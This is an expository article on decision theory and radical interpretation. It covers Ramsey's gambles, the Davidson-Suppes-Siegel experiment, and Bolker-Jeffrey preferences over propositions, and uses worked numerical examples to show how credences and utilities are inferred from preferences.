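# Preferences over propositions and over sentences as evidence of belief and value

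## Background: inferring beliefs and values from preferences

What a person prefers depends on what she believes and what she values. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, usually starts with beliefs and values and derives preferences from them. For example, given how likely someone thinks rain is and how much she minds getting wet, a decision theorist can work out whether she does better to carry an umbrella. With a rich enough record of a person's preferences, an observer might also be able to work backwards to her beliefs and values. The American philosopher Donald Davidson, in the essays of *Problems of Rationality* (2004), hoped to use the same record to work out what her words mean as well.

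### One choice and many explanations

Everyday explanations of action generally pair a belief with a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of someone who flips a switch because he wants the light on and believes that the switch will turn it on. Many different pairs can explain the same action equally well. If Anna takes an umbrella as she leaves the house, the obvious explanation is that she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. But she may think rain unlikely and be wearing a suede coat that one shower would ruin, expect fierce sun and want shade, or believe that the umbrella is her sister's and want to give it back.

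The trouble remains even if Anna cares only about the weather and her clothes. Suppose she loses 1 unit of whatever she cares about by carrying the umbrella and *w* units by getting wet, and she thinks the probability of rain is *p*. If she leaves the umbrella, she expects to lose *p* × *w*, so she takes it when *p* × *w* is more than 1. If she is fairly sure of rain (*p* = 0.8) and mildly dislikes getting wet (*w* = 2), she expects to lose 1.6 without the umbrella, and takes it. She also takes it if she thinks rain is unlikely (*p* = 0.1) but dreads getting wet (*w* = 20), because she then expects to lose 2 without it. An observer sees the same behavior in both cases. He can defend almost any guess about her belief by changing his guess about her desire, a difficulty that Rabinowicz, in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, describes as one of compensatory adjustments.

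Anna now has another choice, between getting a box of chocolates if it rains today and getting the same box if it does not. Her choice doesn't depend on how much she likes chocolates, provided she likes them at all. She bets on rain if *p* = 0.8 and against it if *p* = 0.1, so this choice distinguishes two cases that the umbrella choice did not. Her bet also helps us infer her values from the umbrella choice. If she bets against rain, her *p* is at most one half, and since she still took the umbrella, her disutility from getting wet must be more than 2.

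The two choices together can show what neither shows alone, because both depend on the same belief but involve different values. This inference assumes that the chocolates are worth as much to Anna on a wet day as on a dry one, that she understands the offer, and that the observer knows she understands it.

Her preferences must also be consistent. If she preferred tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, no assignment of values would fit, and the observer could infer nothing from any one of the three. Davidson compares this to measuring length. People can assign numbers to lengths only because "longer than" is transitive. If one thing is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third. He concludes from this parallel that an observer who finds no roughly rational pattern in someone's attitudes has no grounds for crediting her with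 beliefs and desires at all. The arithmetic of the umbrella example relies only on the weaker point that an observer can't infer anything from preferences that form no pattern, and not on this philosophical thesis about what minds are.

### Preference, credence and utility

A preference here is a relation between an agent and two alternatives, one of which she wants more than the other. Choice is the usual sign of a preference, but Anna can prefer that tomorrow be sunny without having any say in it. Davidson treats preference as more basic than simply wanting something, partly because it is often clear that someone wants one thing more than another when it is less clear that she wants either, and partly because preference is more closely tied to choice.

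A credence, or subjective probability, is how strongly an agent believes something, on a scale from 0 to 1. Anna's *p* was her credence in rain. A utility is a number that represents how much an agent wants something to be true. In most versions of the theory, the zero and unit of utility are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, and only comparisons between differences in utility are meaningful. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence that the outcome will follow.

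Davidson illustrates this with a climber who wants to see into the next valley. The easy mountain may or may not give him the view, while the hard one certainly will. He assigns utility 1 to climbing the easy mountain and seeing the valley, 0 to climbing it and not seeing the valley, and ½ to climbing the hard mountain with its guaranteed view. If his credence that he will see the valley from the easy mountain is *p*, the expected utility of climbing it is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. He therefore climbs the easy mountain if he thinks success is more likely than failure, and the hard one if he thinks it is less likely. Davidson then points out that an observer who knows these utilities can infer something about the climber's beliefs from his choice. Similarly, an observer who knows his credences can infer something about his utilities. An observer who knows neither has to infer both from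 the choice alone.

Davidson argues that the evidence should be preferences rather than beliefs. Someone who knows enough of a person's preferences can work out what she believes, but even a complete list of Anna's credences about the weather would leave open whether she minds the rain.

Representation theorems support the inference from preferences back to beliefs and values. Such a theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions (normally including transitivity), then there are credences and utilities such that she prefers one alternative to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Often the theorem also specifies how far these numbers are unique, that is, which other credences and utilities would fit the same preferences equally well. Uniqueness matters as much as existence, because if two assignments both fit all of Anna's preferences, and rain is more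 likely than not on one but less likely than not on the other, then her preferences do not determine what she believes about rain.

A representation theorem establishes only that an agent *can be represented as* having certain credences and utilities, and it does not follow that she has them. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson report this objection in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* and attribute it to Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg. No theorem closes this further gap, so concluding that she has them takes an extra premise, such as that having those beliefs and desires simply consists in having preferences with that structure. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson attribute a premise of this kind to Davidson and to the American philosopher David Lewis. Many economists do without one because they are content to treat people *as if* they had the credences and utilities, but anyone who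 wants to know what Anna really thinks needs such a premise.

### What preferences are about

In the umbrella case, the observer assumed without justification that Anna saw her choice as he did, as one between carrying an umbrella and going without. She may have thought the umbrella was a walking stick.

Philosophers usually take preferences, like beliefs, to be attitudes to propositions. A proposition is the content that a sentence expresses and that someone can believe, want or doubt. A sentence is a string of words in a particular language, so "It is raining" and "Il pleut" are different sentences, but they express the same proposition. A common model identifies a proposition with the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things might be, in which it is true. If preferences are attitudes to propositions, someone who prefers tea to coffee prefers the proposition that they drink tea to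 be true rather than the proposition that they drink coffee. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that even this simple preference is a psychological state with a content, which an observer starting from scratch does not know.

Suppose that Anna wants to meet the mayor. She doesn't know that he is her new neighbour, whom she doesn't want to meet because he drums late at night. "Anna wants to meet the mayor" is true, but replacing "the mayor" with "her neighbour" makes it false, at least as an account of what she has in mind, although both phrases refer to the same man. The same replacement in "Anna lives ten metres from the mayor" leaves that sentence true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the rule that two terms for the same thing can be exchanged without affecting truth. This rule holds for the sentence about where Anna lives but fails for the one about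 what she wants.

An *intentional* attitude is any state of mind directed at something, such as wanting, believing or fearing. An *intensional* attitude, spelled with an "s", is defined by its propositional content, so a true report of it can become false when one description is replaced by another of the same thing. Anna's wish to meet the mayor is both intentional and intensional. An *extensional* relation, such as living ten metres apart, holds between things however anyone describes them.

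An attitude can be intentional (directed at an object) without being intensional (sensitive to how that object is described). This point is central to Rabinowicz's account of Davidson. Suppose Anna holds true the sentence on a banner across the street. The object of her attitude is a string of words. If that sentence is also the longest on display in the town, then she holds true the longest sentence on display in the town, even if she has never thought of it that way. An observer could correctly report that she holds the sentence true without being able to read the banner.

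To record that Anna would rather meet the mayor than stay at home, an interpreter must already know that she thinks of the man as the mayor. Davidson regards this as a fatal drawback of ordinary decision theory for his purposes. The theory derives credences and utilities from preferences between propositions, but it doesn't explain how anyone finds out which propositions the agent is comparing.

### Meaning as a third unknown

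The natural way to find out what Anna wants or believes is to ask her, but her answers reveal this only to someone who knows what her words mean. If she says "I want to meet the mayor" or "It will rain", a listener who understands her seems to have no need to infer her desire or belief from her choices.

Suppose a traveller sees a man look up at a dark sky and hears him say a sentence in a language the traveller doesn't know. The sentence may mean that rain is coming, in which case the man expects rain, or that the clouds will blow over, in which case he expects a dry afternoon. Every guess about the meaning has a matching guess about the belief, just as every guess about Anna's belief had a matching guess about her desire. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Davidson's description of holding a sentence true as a "vector of two forces", what the speaker means by the sentence and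 what he believes about the world. The traveller therefore needs to know the man's beliefs to work out what his sentences mean, and vice versa.

The man's values matter too, because the traveller has been assuming that he was saying what he believed. Davidson imagines someone who says "This pig is fat" to get his listener to buy the pig. He could have said "Isn't this a fat pig?" for the same purpose, and a less scrupulous seller would call a thin pig fat. No rule leads from the meaning of a sentence to the speaker's purpose in uttering it, or from the purpose to the meaning. To judge whether a speaker holds his own sentence true, a listener has to assume a good deal about what the speaker wants.

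So there are three unknowns, belief, value and meaning, and working out each seems to require knowing the others. Davidson called the task of working out all three without knowing any of them in advance "radical interpretation". He meant it as a conceptual exercise that would show how the three depend on one another by showing that someone could, in principle, work them all out together. He did not mean it as an account of how children learn to talk or how travellers get by. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson examine a more ambitious use of radical interpretation, as an argument that the physical facts about a person fix everything she believes, wants and means. That argument would be circular if it began with preferences whose content the observer already knew.

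### "Not", "and" and "or"

Suppose tomorrow will have exactly one of three kinds of weather: no rain, drizzle or a downpour. A proposition about tomorrow's weather can include or leave out each case, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 propositions.

| Cases included | A sentence that expresses the proposition |
|---|---|
| none | It will both rain and not rain. |
| no rain | It will stay dry. |
| drizzle | It will drizzle. |
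| downpour | It will pour. |
| no rain, drizzle | It will not pour. |
| no rain, downpour | It will stay dry or it will pour. |
| drizzle, downpour | It will rain. |
| all three | It will rain or it will not. |

"Not", "and" and "or" are operations on these eight propositions. "Not" turns a proposition into the one that includes exactly the cases it leaves out, so the negation of "it will rain" is "it will stay dry". "And" keeps the cases that two propositions share, so joining "it will not pour" and "it will rain" leaves only drizzle. "Or" combines the cases of both. Applying these operations any number of times always gives one of the eight propositions, so the set is closed under them. The usual logical laws also hold. For example, negating a proposition twice gives it back, and joining a proposition to its negation with "or" gives the tautology, at the bottom of the table, which is true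 in every case. The contradiction, at the top, is true in no case.

A set closed under three operations that obey these laws is a Boolean algebra. One proposition in it implies another when joining the two by "and" returns the first. For example, "it will drizzle" implies "it will rain" because joining them returns "it will drizzle". If Anna's credences are 0.5 in no rain, 0.3 in drizzle and 0.2 in a downpour, her credence in rain must be 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Her credences in the other propositions follow in the same way, with 1 for the tautology and 0 for the contradiction.

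In a language, however, "not", "and" and "or" are words. They are truth-functional connectives, which means that the truth of a compound sentence depends only on the truth of its parts. ("Because" is different, since joining two true sentences with it may make a true sentence or a false one.) Rabinowicz notes that the words correspond closely to the operations but are not the same thing. There are eight propositions about tomorrow's weather but infinitely many sentences, since "it will pour", "it is not the case that it will not pour" and "it will pour and it will pour" are three sentences for one proposition. One gets the eight items back only by grouping sentences that have the same content. Anyone who is given the propositions is also given the operations, but a traveller listening to an unknown language has to discover which of its words, if any, means "and".

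That difference affects where the inference can start. In 1926 the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey devised the first method for extracting both credences and utilities, starting from preferences between gambles much like Anna's chocolates. In the 1960s Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey replaced the gambles with propositions in a Boolean algebra. Davidson kept their constraints but replaced the propositions with sentences that the agent understands and the observer does not. His evidence was the agent's preference that one sentence rather than another be true. All of them had to determine which preferences an observer can record before he knows what the agent believes, values and means, and how much follows from those preferences.

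## 1926 to 1957: preferences between gambles

Anna's bet on the weather showed whether she thought rain more likely than not, but not how much more likely. Ramsey's *Truth and probability*, written in 1926 and published posthumously in 1931, gives a method for measuring how strongly a person believes something. Elliott notes in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* that Ramsey meant his representation theorem as the basis for defining credence and utility.

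Ramsey's gambles have the form "A if E, B if not E". The agent gets outcome A if the proposition E is true and outcome B if it is false. If her credence in E is *c*, and u(A) stands for the utility of A, the expected utility of the gamble is

*c* × u(A) + (1 − *c*) × u(B).

Suppose she is indifferent between this gamble and getting some outcome C for certain. Then u(C) equals that sum, but the observer can't yet solve the equation. Ramsey started by finding one proposition whose credence he could establish without knowing any utilities.

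### A proposition believed to degree one half

Suppose Anna would rather have a certain book than a certain pen, and let *p* be any proposition. One gamble gives her the book if *p* is true and the pen if it is false, and another gives her the pen if *p* is true and the book if it is false. As with the chocolates, she will attach the better prize to whichever side she thinks more likely. If she doesn't care which gamble she gets, her credence in *p* is one half. Writing *x* for the utility of the book and *y* for that of the pen, her indifference means that

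*c* × *x* + (1 − *c*) × *y* = *c* × *y* + (1 − *c*) × *x*,

which rearranges to (2*c* − 1) × (*x* − *y*) = 0. She prefers the book, so *x* − *y* is not zero, and *c* must be ½. The observer never has to find out what *x* and *y* are.

This works only if *p* is what Ramsey called ethically neutral, meaning that whether *p* is true makes no difference to how much the agent values the outcomes that come with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* shows where the derivation uses this condition. Strictly, the equation contains four utilities, those of the book with *p*, the book without *p*, the pen with *p* and the pen without *p*, and neutrality reduces them to one for the book and one for the pen.

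If *p* is not neutral, swapping the prizes can give a misleading result. Suppose the prizes are a ticket for an open-air concert and a cinema voucher, and *p* is the proposition that it will rain. To Anna, the ticket is worth 4 units more than the voucher on a dry day, but only 1 unit more on a wet day. She will be indifferent between the two gambles when *c* × 1 = (1 − *c*) × 4, which means her credence in rain, *c*, is 0.8. An observer who took rain to be neutral would infer from her indifference that her credence was 0.5.

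Ramsey assumed that an agent has some neutral proposition of this kind. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott points out how much of the system depends on that assumption and offers a new theorem that does not use it.

### From even gambles to any credence

Once the observer has found a neutral proposition *p* with credence one half, the expected utility of any gamble on it lies halfway between the utilities of the two prizes. If Anna is indifferent between "A if *p*, D if not" and "B if *p*, C if not", then u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), and so u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D). The observer can therefore use Anna's preferences between gambles to compare differences in utility, as a utility scale requires.

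Let A be a month in Venice and B a month at Anna's desk, and give them the arbitrary utilities 10 and 0. If Anna finds some outcome exactly as good as an even gamble between A and B, that outcome has utility 5. An outcome as good as an even gamble between A and the outcome at 5 has utility 7.5, and further halving gives outcomes at 6.25, 6.875 and 7.1875. Now let C be a week in Paris. If she likes C more than the outcome at 6.875 but less than the one at 7.1875, its utility is about 7. The observer can narrow the gap as far as he likes, provided he doesn't run out of outcomes to compare. Suppose he settles on 7.

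He can now measure her credence in something that has nothing to do with *p*. Let E be the proposition that the new bridge will open on time, and suppose Anna is indifferent between C for certain and "A if E, B if not E". Then

7 = *c* × 10 + (1 − *c*) × 0,

so her credence in E is 0.7. In general, *c* is u(C) − u(B) divided by u(A) − u(B). The arbitrary starting numbers drop out of this fraction. If the observer had given A and B the utilities 50 and 30, C would have come out at 44, and 14 divided by 20 is again 0.7.

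The answer also depends on assumptions beyond Anna's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Ramsey's definition presupposes that an agent's credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. The observer must also assume that Anna ranks gambles by expected utility. Elliott stresses that credences and utilities are unique only relative to an assumed rule for combining them, and he mentions the philosopher Lara Buchak, whose rule allows for an agent's attitude to risk. If Anna is cautious and weights the better prize by the square of her credence in winning it, then with the same three utilities her indifference would imply a credence of about 0.84.

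In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey stopped interpreting subjective probability psychologically and instead treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

### The Stanford experiment

Ramsey's proposal attracted little attention at first. The Stanford philosopher Patrick Suppes called it "unduly neglected" in *Role of Subjective Probability Utility in Decision Making*. In the first half of 1954 he, Davidson and the psychologist Sidney Siegel tried a version of it on students. The three gave the details in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (1955) and covered the experiments again in a 1957 book, *Decision Making*.

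Davidson and his colleagues wanted to avoid a shortcut taken by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee at Harvard, who had measured the utility of small sums by assuming that their subjects' credences matched the objective odds. Davidson and his colleagues replied that one could just as well assume that people value every cent equally and use the same choices to calculate their credences. In *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, Davidson and Suppes (1956) objected similarly that the standard theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern relies on numerical probabilities without tying them to observable behavior.

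The experimenters needed Ramsey's neutral proposition, which was hard to find. They tried heads against tails, odd against even on a die, and two coins that matched against two that didn't, but most subjects favoured one side or the other every time. They finally succeeded with a die that had the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, and with two more dice of the same kind. In a typical offer, a subject could bet on ZOJ, to win 5 cents or lose 5, or on ZEJ, to win 6 cents or lose 5. All nineteen subjects always chose the extra cent, whichever syllable it was attached to, and the experimenters concluded that the subjects thought the two syllables equally likely. This is only approximate, since someone who values every cent alike would make the same choices with any credence in ZOJ between about 0.48 and 0.52.

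The subjects were male students whom the university's employment service had sent to staple for a dollar an hour. On arrival, each learned that he could instead take part in an experiment and gamble with his two dollars of pay. If he lost it all, he would have to staple for the rest of the time without pay. Only one student declined. The experimenters had privately promised the employment service that no one would average less than two dollars a session.

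To measure utilities, Davidson and colleagues assigned −1 to losing 4 cents and 1 to winning 6 cents. They then looked for a sum that would make the subject indifferent between losing 4 cents for certain and an even gamble between winning 6 cents and getting that sum. Its utility had to be −3, because −1 is halfway between 1 and −3. From there they worked outwards to sums with utilities of 3, −5 and 5. Subjects had to choose one option each time, so they could not report indifference. The experimenter instead changed one amount until the choice flipped, which showed only that the point of indifference lay between two sums.

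| Utility | Cents, if every cent counts alike | Cents for subject 1 | Cents for subject 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −24 | −18 to −15 | −35 to −29 |
| −3 | −14 | −11 to −10 | −12 to −11 |
| −1 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 16 | 11 to 12 | 16 to 18 |
| 5 | 26 | 14 to 18 | 43 to 50 |

Any set of answers would have produced some numbers, so the experimenters checked whether the numbers measured anything by testing further indifferences that should follow from them. For example, an even gamble between winning 6 cents and the sum with utility −5 should be exactly as good as one between losing 4 cents and the sum with utility −3, because the utilities in each pair add up to −4. Fifteen of the nineteen subjects passed all the checks the experimenters ran. Of the other four, two had been reluctant to gamble with their pay at all, and two were very tense, asked for advice and seemed to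 know that their choices were erratic.

Twelve of the fifteen subjects did not value every cent equally. Subject 1, for example, chose between two 50-50 gambles. In one he would lose 4 cents or win *x*, and in the other he would win 6 cents or 11 cents. Someone who cared only about the average payout would switch to the first gamble once *x* passed 21 cents. Subject 1 switched somewhere between 14 and 18 cents, as the theory predicted from his utilities.

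The test was somewhat easier to pass than one might assume from the score of fifteen out of nineteen. Someone who enjoys gambling for its own sake will accept a worse gamble in place of a certain loss, which distorts the first measurement and every later one that depends on it. When the first check suggested such a distortion, as it did for a third of the subjects, the experimenters changed the starting sum by a cent and began again until the check came out right. For those subjects, the first check was then little evidence for the theory, although the later ones still were. The experimenter also knew which answers would confirm the theory when he made up his offers, and the report lists this among the weaknesses of the design.

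After measuring utilities, the experimenters measured credences for seven of the successful subjects. They asked about one face of a four-sided die, which had an objective chance of ¼. They could measure each subject's credence with three different sets of prizes, and the three results would overlap if the prizes made no difference. Subject 9's results overlapped, putting his credence between 0.21 and 0.24. For subject 12, one set of prizes gave a figure of at least 0.41 and another a figure of at most 0.35, so no single credence fitted both. The results overlapped for five of the seven subjects, and four of those five thought the face less likely than it was. Davidson and his colleagues attached little weight to these few results. Their theory also placed weaker constraints on credences than the probability calculus does. It required credences in an event and its opposite to add up to 1,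 but credences in other mutually exclusive events did not have to be additive, partly because they had seen evidence that people's credences often aren't.

### What the subjects understood, and when they changed their minds

The fifteen successes depended on subjects choosing consistently, which they didn't do in pilot trials. A few wins or losses in a row made people optimistic or pessimistic, and when one syllable came up three times running, most subjects temporarily thought it less likely to come up again. To prevent this, the experimenters rotated the dice and postponed most payouts until the end. With these changes, subjects hardly ever reversed a choice within a session.

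When eight of them came back days or weeks later, the experimenters could compare 48 old ranges with new ones. The ranges were identical in 23 cases and at least overlapped in 42, which is impressive because nobody had told the subjects what they had chosen before. But a few years later, Davidson and Marschak's *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958) started from the observation that people do not always choose the same way between the same options, even when nothing relevant seems to have changed. This matters for Ramsey's method because the observer has to combine many preferences to get one number. If Anna's week in Paris was worth 7 on Monday and she considers the gamble on the bridge on Thursday, the 0.7 is her credence only if her utilities did not change in between.

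Four of the six comparisons that failed to overlap came from one man, subject 4. In his first session he passed every check, and his utilities were consistent with valuing each cent equally. In his second, the sum with utility −3 went from a loss of 14 or 15 cents to a loss of 7 or 8, and the sum with utility 3 dropped from at least 14 cents to at most 11. He was a foreign student who had some difficulty with English, and Davidson and colleagues thought this might have affected his behavior. He may have come to care about money differently, or he may have misunderstood the offers in one or both sessions. His choices alone don't settle which, and without the second session his first utilities would have been accepted along with the other subjects'.

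Davidson later treated this as a general problem. The experimenter describes the options, so the subject is in effect choosing between sentences, and the experimenter assumes he knows what those sentences mean to the subject. Davidson said that experimental results had repeatedly challenged this assumption.

The problem remains even when choices are consistent. Suppose an experimenter offers Anna a prize "if the next train is late". He means late by any amount, but she takes "late" to mean at least a quarter of an hour late, as many regular passengers would. Her choices yield a credence of 0.7, which is her credence in a long delay. The experimenter records it as her credence in any delay, which may be 0.9. Her preferences are transitive, and she may pass every check of the kind the Stanford team ran, because she has understood the word the same way throughout. The experimenter will discover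 the mistake only if he asks her what she meant, and then he relies on his understanding of her answer.

This problem is usually manageable in a laboratory. The Stanford experimenters explained the game, let their subjects practise and suggested that they write down each offer. The problem is more serious for Davidson's radical interpreter, because he can't explain a game in words he doesn't yet understand.

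### Prizes that events could not bring about

Gambles raise a further difficulty, even if Anna and the experimenter understand each other perfectly. A gamble connects an event with a prize. When a student at Stanford bet on ZOJ, the connection was obvious because a man sat across the table with poker chips, ready to pay him if ZOJ came up. Davidson observes that the connection is presumably causal, and that the agent has to accept it for her preference to reveal anything.

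Small sums of money suit this arrangement unusually well. An experimenter can make almost any event pay out 11 cents. Money also comes in fine steps, and Davidson and colleagues admitted that they could not easily see how to apply their method to some other kinds of alternatives. But most of what people care about isn't money, and the agent's preferences over gambles are supposed to reveal how much she wants those things too.

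Suppose the observer wants to know how much Anna values peace in a distant country. Following Ramsey, he would ask her to compare gambles such as "peace if this card is red, war if it is black". Anna knows that no card could have that effect, so she can't take the offer at face value, as the student took his. Other gambles are even harder to take seriously, such as one that promises an afternoon of sunbathing tomorrow if it rains all day. Yet the observer may need gambles like these, because he has to be free to attach the outcomes he is measuring to the events he is using to measure them.

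One reply is that Anna has preferences about things she cannot control, such as tomorrow's weather, so perhaps she can also prefer one impossible gamble to another. She might imagine a powerful being who has promised to end the war if the card is red. But then she is imagining a very different world, and the observer wants her credences and utilities in the actual world. A world in which cards decide wars may horrify her, and then the card's colour is no longer neutral. She may also suspect that a being who can end a war has some control over the cards.

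Davidson raises both of these worries with a more modest example, a coin toss with a horse as the prize. The agent must not care for its own sake whether the coin lands heads, and her thoughts about how likely she is to win a horse must not affect her credence in heads. An experimenter can pick situations where these conditions might hold. Someone who wants to interpret everything a person thinks and says can't be so selective, and can't tell which of her sentences describe gambles until he understands much of her language. Davidson therefore turned to Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory, which doesn't use gambles directly.

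## 1965 to 1983: preferences over propositions

Jeffrey published *The Logic of Decision* in 1965 and revised it in 1983. Ramsey had attached prizes to events, but Jeffrey joined alternatives with "or". Anna can consider the proposition that it will drizzle or pour tomorrow without imagining a card that ends wars, so she can keep all her actual beliefs about what causes what. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, reports that Jeffrey considered this the main advantage of his theory.

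Bolker supplied the mathematics, which he published in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and applied to preferences in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). The 1966 paper shares its title with his Harvard dissertation of April 1965. Jeffrey notes in *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* (1978) that Bolker's theorem came before the 1965 book and made it possible.

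### One kind of object

The main rival was the theory in statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage distinguished states of nature, such as rain, from outcomes, such as getting wet. He defined an act as an assignment of an outcome to every state. Credences apply to states, utilities apply primarily to outcomes, and preferences are between acts.

In Jeffrey's theory, "it will rain", "Anna will get wet" and "Anna will take her umbrella" are all propositions, and each has both a credence and a utility. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn accordingly classed Jeffrey's and Bolker's theories as "mono-set" theories. Write P(A) for an agent's credence in A and U(A) for its utility, which Jeffrey called its desirability. If A and B are exclusive, meaning that they can't both be true, then

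U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The utility of the disjunction is an average of the two utilities, weighted by how likely each proposition is if one of them is true. As before, Anna's credences are 0.3 in drizzle and 0.2 in a downpour. If drizzle has utility −0.5 for her and a downpour −1.75, the utility of rain is (−0.15 − 0.35) / 0.5 = −1. One can think of this as how good or bad the news of rain would be for her before she knows how hard it will rain.

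Acts work in the same way. "Anna leaves her umbrella" is true if she leaves it and it rains, or if she leaves it and it stays dry. Her credence in rain is 0.8 and getting wet has utility −2, so leaving the umbrella has utility −1.6. Taking it has utility −1, so she prefers to take it, as before. The weight on rain is her credence in rain *given that she leaves the umbrella*, which is still 0.8 because leaving it gives her no evidence about the weather.

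Jeffrey's theory also removes the special status of outcomes. Savage gave a refreshing swim with friends as an example of an outcome. Broome objects that a swimmer may get cramp, and a swimmer with cramp may drown, so how much someone wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks cramp and drowning are. If the swim is worth 10 without cramp and −30 with it, and she thinks cramp is 5% likely, then the swim is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8. The −30 is itself an average over drowning and not drowning. Savage could stop dividing outcomes at a convenient point when working on a practical problem, but in Jeffrey's theory every utility depends on beliefs as well as wants.

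### Four conditions on preference

So far the credences and utilities have been given. Bolker and Jeffrey start with preferences alone and state conditions under which such numbers exist.

**Ordering.** The agent can compare any two propositions other than the contradiction, and her preferences are transitive. Real people often can't say which of two things they prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in asking only that the agent could fill the gaps in her preferences without violating any requirement of rationality. Different ways of filling them may lead to different credences, so gaps leave an observer less sure what her credences are.

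**Continuity** requires that Anna's attitude not jump when an endless series of ever weaker (or ever stronger) propositions reaches its limit. Take the propositions that the new bridge will open within one year, within two years, and so on. Their disjunction is that it will open at some time. If Anna ranks this disjunction above one proposition, C, and below another, B, then she must also rank "within *n* years" between C and B once *n* is large enough.

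**Averaging** is a condition on preferences over exclusive propositions A and B. If the agent prefers A to B, she ranks "A or B" strictly between them. If she is indifferent between A and B, she is also indifferent between each of them and "A or B". Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, defends this by arguing that a prospect can't be better than the best way it could come true, or worse than the worst.

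Averaging resembles the much-criticised independence condition of other theories, which implies that a gamble between two prospects ranks between them whatever the probabilities. Broome points out that averaging is much weaker, because the weights can only be the agent's own credences. It is still open to dispute, and Rabinowicz adapts an objection to independence from the economist Maurice Allais. Suppose a cautious person prefers a million dollars for certain to a 90% chance of five million, and thinks she is equally likely to get either offer. The disjunction of the two gives her a 50% chance of one million, a 45% chance of five million and a 5% chance of nothing. Rabinowicz suggests that, since she now risks getting nothing anyway, she may prefer the 90% chance of five million to the disjunction.

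If so, she ranks the disjunction below both of the ways it could come true, which is inconsistent with Bradley's rationale. She might reply that the million attracted her because it was certain, and the disjunction removes that certainty. Whether or not her reply is reasonable, no credences and utilities of Jeffrey's kind fit her preferences.

**Impartiality.** Suppose the agent is indifferent between two exclusive propositions, A and B, and ranks a third proposition, C, which is exclusive with both, above or below them. If she is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", she must also be indifferent between "A or D" and "B or D" for every D that is exclusive with A and B.

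This condition is less obvious than the others. It is meant to make a test for equal credence reliable. Suppose Anna's friend Ben may visit by train or by bus, and she doesn't care which, but she would be sorry if he didn't come. A visit has utility 10 for her and no visit has utility 0. Her credences are 0.4 that he will come by train, 0.2 that he will come by bus and 0.4 that he won't come. "Ben will come by train or not at all" then has utility 4 / 0.8 = 5, while "Ben will come by bus or not at all" has utility 2 / 0.6, or about 3.3. She prefers the first because a visit is more likely if it is true. If she thought train and bus equally likely, she would be indifferent between the two.

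The general reason is a short piece of algebra. Let A and B both have utility *u*, let C have utility *w*, and let the credences in A, B and C be *p*, *q* and *r*. Then

U(A or C) − U(B or C) = *r* × (*p* − *q*) × (*u* − *w*) / [(*p* + *r*) × (*q* + *r*)].

Since *r* isn't zero and *u* differs from *w*, the difference is zero exactly when *p* = *q*. An observer can therefore discover that Anna thinks train and bus equally likely without knowing any of the numbers. Impartiality ensures that he gets the same answer if he replaces "Ben won't come" with, for example, "Ben won't come but will send a present". Without impartiality, different prizes could imply different credences, as the Stanford experimenters found with subject 12.

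Broome objects that the only explanation of why the condition is reasonable relies on the averaging formula, which the conditions are supposed to establish. He adds that Savage has the same problem. Savage, like Ramsey, tests whether two events are equally likely by swapping the prizes attached to them, and his fourth postulate requires the answer to be the same for any pair of unequal prizes. The explanation for that requirement also relies on expected utility. Bradley makes the same criticism of both conditions and uses it to recommend his own axioms.

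### Bolker's existence theorem

The theorem also requires the algebra of propositions to be *atomless* and *complete*. An algebra is atomless if, for every proposition except the contradiction, it contains a strictly stronger consistent one. For example, "it will pour and the last bus will be late" is stronger than "it will pour", and there must be something stronger still. An algebra is complete if every set of its propositions, even an infinite one, has a conjunction and a disjunction in the algebra. These requirements cause trouble when sentences replace propositions, because a language may not contain enough sentences to meet them.

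Given such an algebra and preferences that meet the four conditions, Bolker's existence theorem guarantees two measures, P and V. A measure assigns numbers that add up across exclusive items, so P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) and V(A or B) = V(A) + V(B) whenever A and B are exclusive. P is a probability measure, with P = 1 for the tautology. V is a signed measure, meaning that it can take negative values. The agent prefers A to B exactly when

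V(A) / P(A) > V(B) / P(B).

The utility of A is the quotient U(A) = V(A) / P(A). V is therefore utility multiplied by credence, and Broome regards it as just a convenient construction. It is convenient because V, unlike utility, can be added across incompatible propositions. In the weather example, V is −0.15 for drizzle and −0.35 for a downpour, so it is −0.5 for rain, and dividing by the credence of 0.5 gives the utility of −1 again. Summing V and P separately over incompatible propositions, then dividing the first sum by the second, gives the averaging formula.

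The quotient also explains why the contradiction has no place in the ranking. Both measures give it 0, and 0 divided by 0 is undefined. No other proposition can have credence zero. If Anna preferred A to B but had no credence in B, adding B to A would leave the average unchanged, and she would be indifferent between A and "A or B", contrary to averaging. Broome notes Bolker's reply that one can leave any proposition with zero credence out of the algebra. This excludes some things that seem possible, such as a dart hitting one exact point, but the atomless algebra has no such infinitely precise propositions anyway.

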